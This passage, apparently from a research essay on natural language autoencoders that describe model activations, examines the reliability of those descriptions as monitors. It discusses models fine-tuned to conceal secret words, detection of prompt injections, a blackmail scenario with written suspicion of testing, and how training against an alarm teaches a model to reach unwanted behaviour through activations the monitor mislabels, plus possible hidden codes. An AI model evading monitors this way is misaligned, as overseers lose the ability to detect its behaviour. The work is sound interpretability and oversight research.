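If V contains every possible method, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it equals the R² of linear regression multiplied by the total variance. Similarly, if an NLA's reconstructor is the best in its family, the V-information that a description provides about the activation is FVE times the total variance. FVE therefore measures what the reconstructor can get from a description, which may differ from what a human reader can get, because the human belongs to a different V.

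Suppose an NLA's private code swaps "market" and "forest", and the two places are equally common. Its reconstructor still gets 1 bit from each description. A person can either ignore the text or believe it to some degree. Ignoring it works best, so the V-information for that person is zero. Someone who doesn't know about the swap and gives the named place a probability of 90 per cent does 2.3 bits worse per description than a coin toss. Even a text that is useful on average can do harm in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of V-information for individual cases, which is negative when a model would have predicted better without the input.

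A reader can misinterpret a summary even when no code is involved. Blasi Núñez and colleagues asked an AI agent to work out how someone had fine-tuned a model, for example to give risky financial advice. The agent read NLA descriptions of the differences between the original model's activations and the fine-tuned model's. Its reports averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.18 when it used an activation oracle, 3.55 with a method that needs no training, and 1.80 when it could only question the models. Some NLA descriptions mentioned the right subject, but nearly all opened with a remark about genre or format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent mistook this recurring remark for the main finding.

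Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing quality of their NLA descriptions declined steadily during training. In informal experiments, removing a logarithm from the verbalizer's reward produced much clearer writing at the same FVE, although training took longer and scores on some other tests fell slightly. Descriptions that score equally well with the reconstructor can therefore differ greatly in how clear they are to a person.

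Processing data can never increase mutual information, but it can increase V-information. For example, decrypting a message increases V-information for anyone who can read the plain text. Rewriting a muddled description in clear English could likewise help a person, even if it removes details that the reconstructor used. To find out, researchers should test how well the intended readers make their decision with and without the description. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated from samples, with a smaller error when V is simpler.

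### The network stays the same

Fine-tuning can change both the activations and what later layers do with them. Training a new verbalizer for every version of a model would be expensive, so auditors would like to reuse the old one.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used four open models and three copies of each, fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They applied the original model's verbalizer to each copy without further training. Its descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions, depending on the copy.

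The verbalizer could not have guessed the word from the text, because the prompts contained none of the three words and the chat template and user's message were identical for the three copies of each model. On this shared text, descriptions named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. The experiment is close to the one Denamganaï proposed, except that it used fine-tuning instead of steering to create the difference. Unlike the verbalizer in the audit of Haiku 3.5, these verbalizers could not have inherited the secret, because they started as copies of the original models.

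However, a single word is easy to recognise. In Blasi Núñez and colleagues' tests, descriptions often mentioned "book" even when the model was hiding a different word, so a high success rate for the model that hid "book" was weak evidence that the descriptions had revealed its word.

Reconstruction also transferred fairly well to lightly modified models. Across 20 secret-word copies of each model, the average change in FVE for Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models was between −0.05 and +0.10. FVE fell substantially for Llama-3.3-70B. But in Torrielli and colleagues' tests, which included copies of Llama, descriptions still named the secret word at 14 per cent of positions or more, so the verbalizer was still of some use despite the fall in FVE. The original NLA no longer worked on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more heavily modified model trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly of code.

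Neither test would detect a change confined to the layers after the one the NLA reads. Suppose fine-tuning moves the threshold from 4 to 5 in the 16-state example but doesn't change a and b. The activations, their descriptions and the FVE would stay the same, but some of the answers would change. An auditor who reuses a verbalizer therefore needs to repeat the intervention tests on the new model as well as check the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is worse, further training on the new model's activations may restore it.

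### One layer and one position are enough

Later computation can use attention to get information from other token positions, so even a complete record of the summarised activation doesn't capture all the information available to the network.

Splitting information between places also makes it harder to compress. When one activation holds both a and b, a single yes/no label is enough for the decision. If a is at one token and b at another, and each needs its own summary, the summary of a has to keep every value distinct, because any two values of a give different answers for some b. The same is true of b. The two summaries then take 4 bits in total, compared with 0.95 for the yes/no label, and neither alone is enough to determine the answer.

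Descriptions of most positions may be irrelevant to an auditor's question. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every token in four datasets of concealment and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it). In three of the datasets, between 1.3 and 30 per cent of descriptions concerned the threat, depending on the dataset and model. If 1.3 per cent of a transcript's descriptions are relevant, a random sample of 50 positions will include a relevant one only about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 random positions to measure awareness of testing. In their blackmail scenario, even descriptions of tokens right beside the model's written suspicion did not mention it.

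The best activations to examine also depend on the question. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that differences between a fine-tuned model and the original were most revealing before the user's message and least revealing in the assistant's reply section. At most positions where descriptions named the secret word, they did not mention concealment. The layer matters too, as in the audit of Haiku 3.5.

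Describing every position would solve the sampling problem, but each description in Torrielli and colleagues' study took about 130 tokens to write. They therefore trained a simple classifier to choose positions from the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the system message or the user's. It usually worked better than signals from inside the model. On three of the four datasets, describing the top 5 per cent of positions achieved about 96 per cent of the success rate of describing them all. But the threat was in a fixed part of the conversation in each dataset, so the method might fail against an attacker who put it somewhere else. Reading several layers at once, as Bazzani and Mossing's NLA does, addresses the separate problem of choosing which layer to read.

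### Nobody trains the model to look good to the summary

Suppose developers use a summary to detect unwanted behaviour and train the model to trigger fewer detections. The model can score better either by no longer producing the behaviour or by producing it through activations that the summary labels harmless. Training rewards both changes equally, and the second is possible whenever the summary mislabels some activation that leads to the behaviour.

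In the 16-state example, let "yes" be the unwanted behaviour and let the alarm sound when a is at least 2. The alarm catches five of the six pairs that lead to "yes" and misses only (1,3). Suppose training then rewards the model for avoiding the alarm, while something else in training still rewards "yes". Moving from (2,2) to (1,3) earns both rewards, and if the model learns to make that move, the alarm misses every remaining "yes". The alarm's accuracy before training doesn't predict its accuracy afterwards, because training favours the rare cases where the alarm fails.

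Developers can also apply this pressure indirectly. If they keep adjusting a model until its descriptions look harmless, or train several versions and release the one with the fewest alarms, they select partly for errors in the summary. Training an NLA also puts some of this pressure on its own text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough of it would probably lead the verbalizer and reconstructor to develop a hidden code, though they have not seen this in their runs.

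NLAs are currently too slow to describe every token of a large training run, which limits their direct use in training. SAEs and linear probes take much less compute, so developers are more likely to train against those first. As a precaution, developers can keep at least one summary out of training and model selection and use it only for the final check. This may still fail if that summary has the same blind spots as the one used in training. If a summary's labels matched the behaviour exactly, training could not change the labels without changing the behaviour. But the summary would then have to classify every activation the model could learn to produce correctly, including those that no current input produces.

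### Does an activation have content apart from its use?

Treating two activations as equivalent when later layers use them the same way doesn't settle the philosophical question of what makes an activation represent something. An activation at "Dallas" may represent Texas because of how later layers use it, or regardless of whether anything uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether a vector's content depends on its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other representations.

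In the 1980s, the philosopher Ruth Millikan began developing an influential answer based on use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Millikan treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has shaped to work together. The message's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past success. For example, when a frog sees a small, dark, moving object, a visual signal makes it shoot out its tongue. The signal means "frog food here" rather than "small, dark, moving object here", because the reflex survived by feeding frogs. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies the same reasoning to monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call and look up at another. Each call is true when that response would help the listener survive.

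This account is not limited to brains. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends similar theories for machine learning, and concludes that finding out what a language model represents requires studying the mechanisms that use its activations. In a network, the later layers would be the consumers, and training would take the place of evolution. In Gemma, "Texas" was easy to read from the activation at the final position, but the model did not use it there. On this view, the activation would carry information about Texas without representing it. This would be true even if an auditor could read the activation, because training did not shape it for the auditor's use.

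Critics doubt that the way a representation is used is enough to determine what it represents. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind animals that acquire a brain state triggered by red, which leads them to climb hills at dawn to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Only the escape from predators helps them survive, so Millikan's theory implies that the state represents a place free of predators, though it seems more natural to say that it represents red. Nicholas Shea proposed adding an input condition, that simple representations must also correlate with what they represent. Millikan wrote a reply to clarify the theory, and rejects the common reading that the consumer alone determines content. Millikan's later work gives the producer a larger role.

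Geiger and colleagues also require use, but not a history of selection. In their account, a state represents a property in some task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. A state's content comes from its place in a causal model, which includes both its causes and its effects.

The two approaches can disagree about what a system represents. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the task with shapes and faces. One unit records whether the shapes match. A second unit computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. Changing the first unit alone has no effect, so it is hard to see what that unit could represent on a consumer-based account. But if an experimenter also rewires the second unit in the right way, the circuit behaves as though it had compared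 the shapes, compared the faces and then compared the two results. Geiger and colleagues accept that in this sense the circuit does represent whether the shapes match. They add that such an elaborate intervention may help little in predicting what the system will do with new inputs, and that people often want explanations in order to make such predictions.

The choice of theory affects which label an auditor should write. In Khanzadeh and colleagues' digit puzzle, large digits were always red, so a unit could respond only to colour and still be rewarded because the digits were large. Under a consumer-based account, the unit's content could therefore be "large", and its response to a small red digit would be a mistake. Under an account based on inputs, its content would be "red", and the same response would be correct. Someone who reads the label "large" will wrongly expect the unit not to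 respond to a small red digit.
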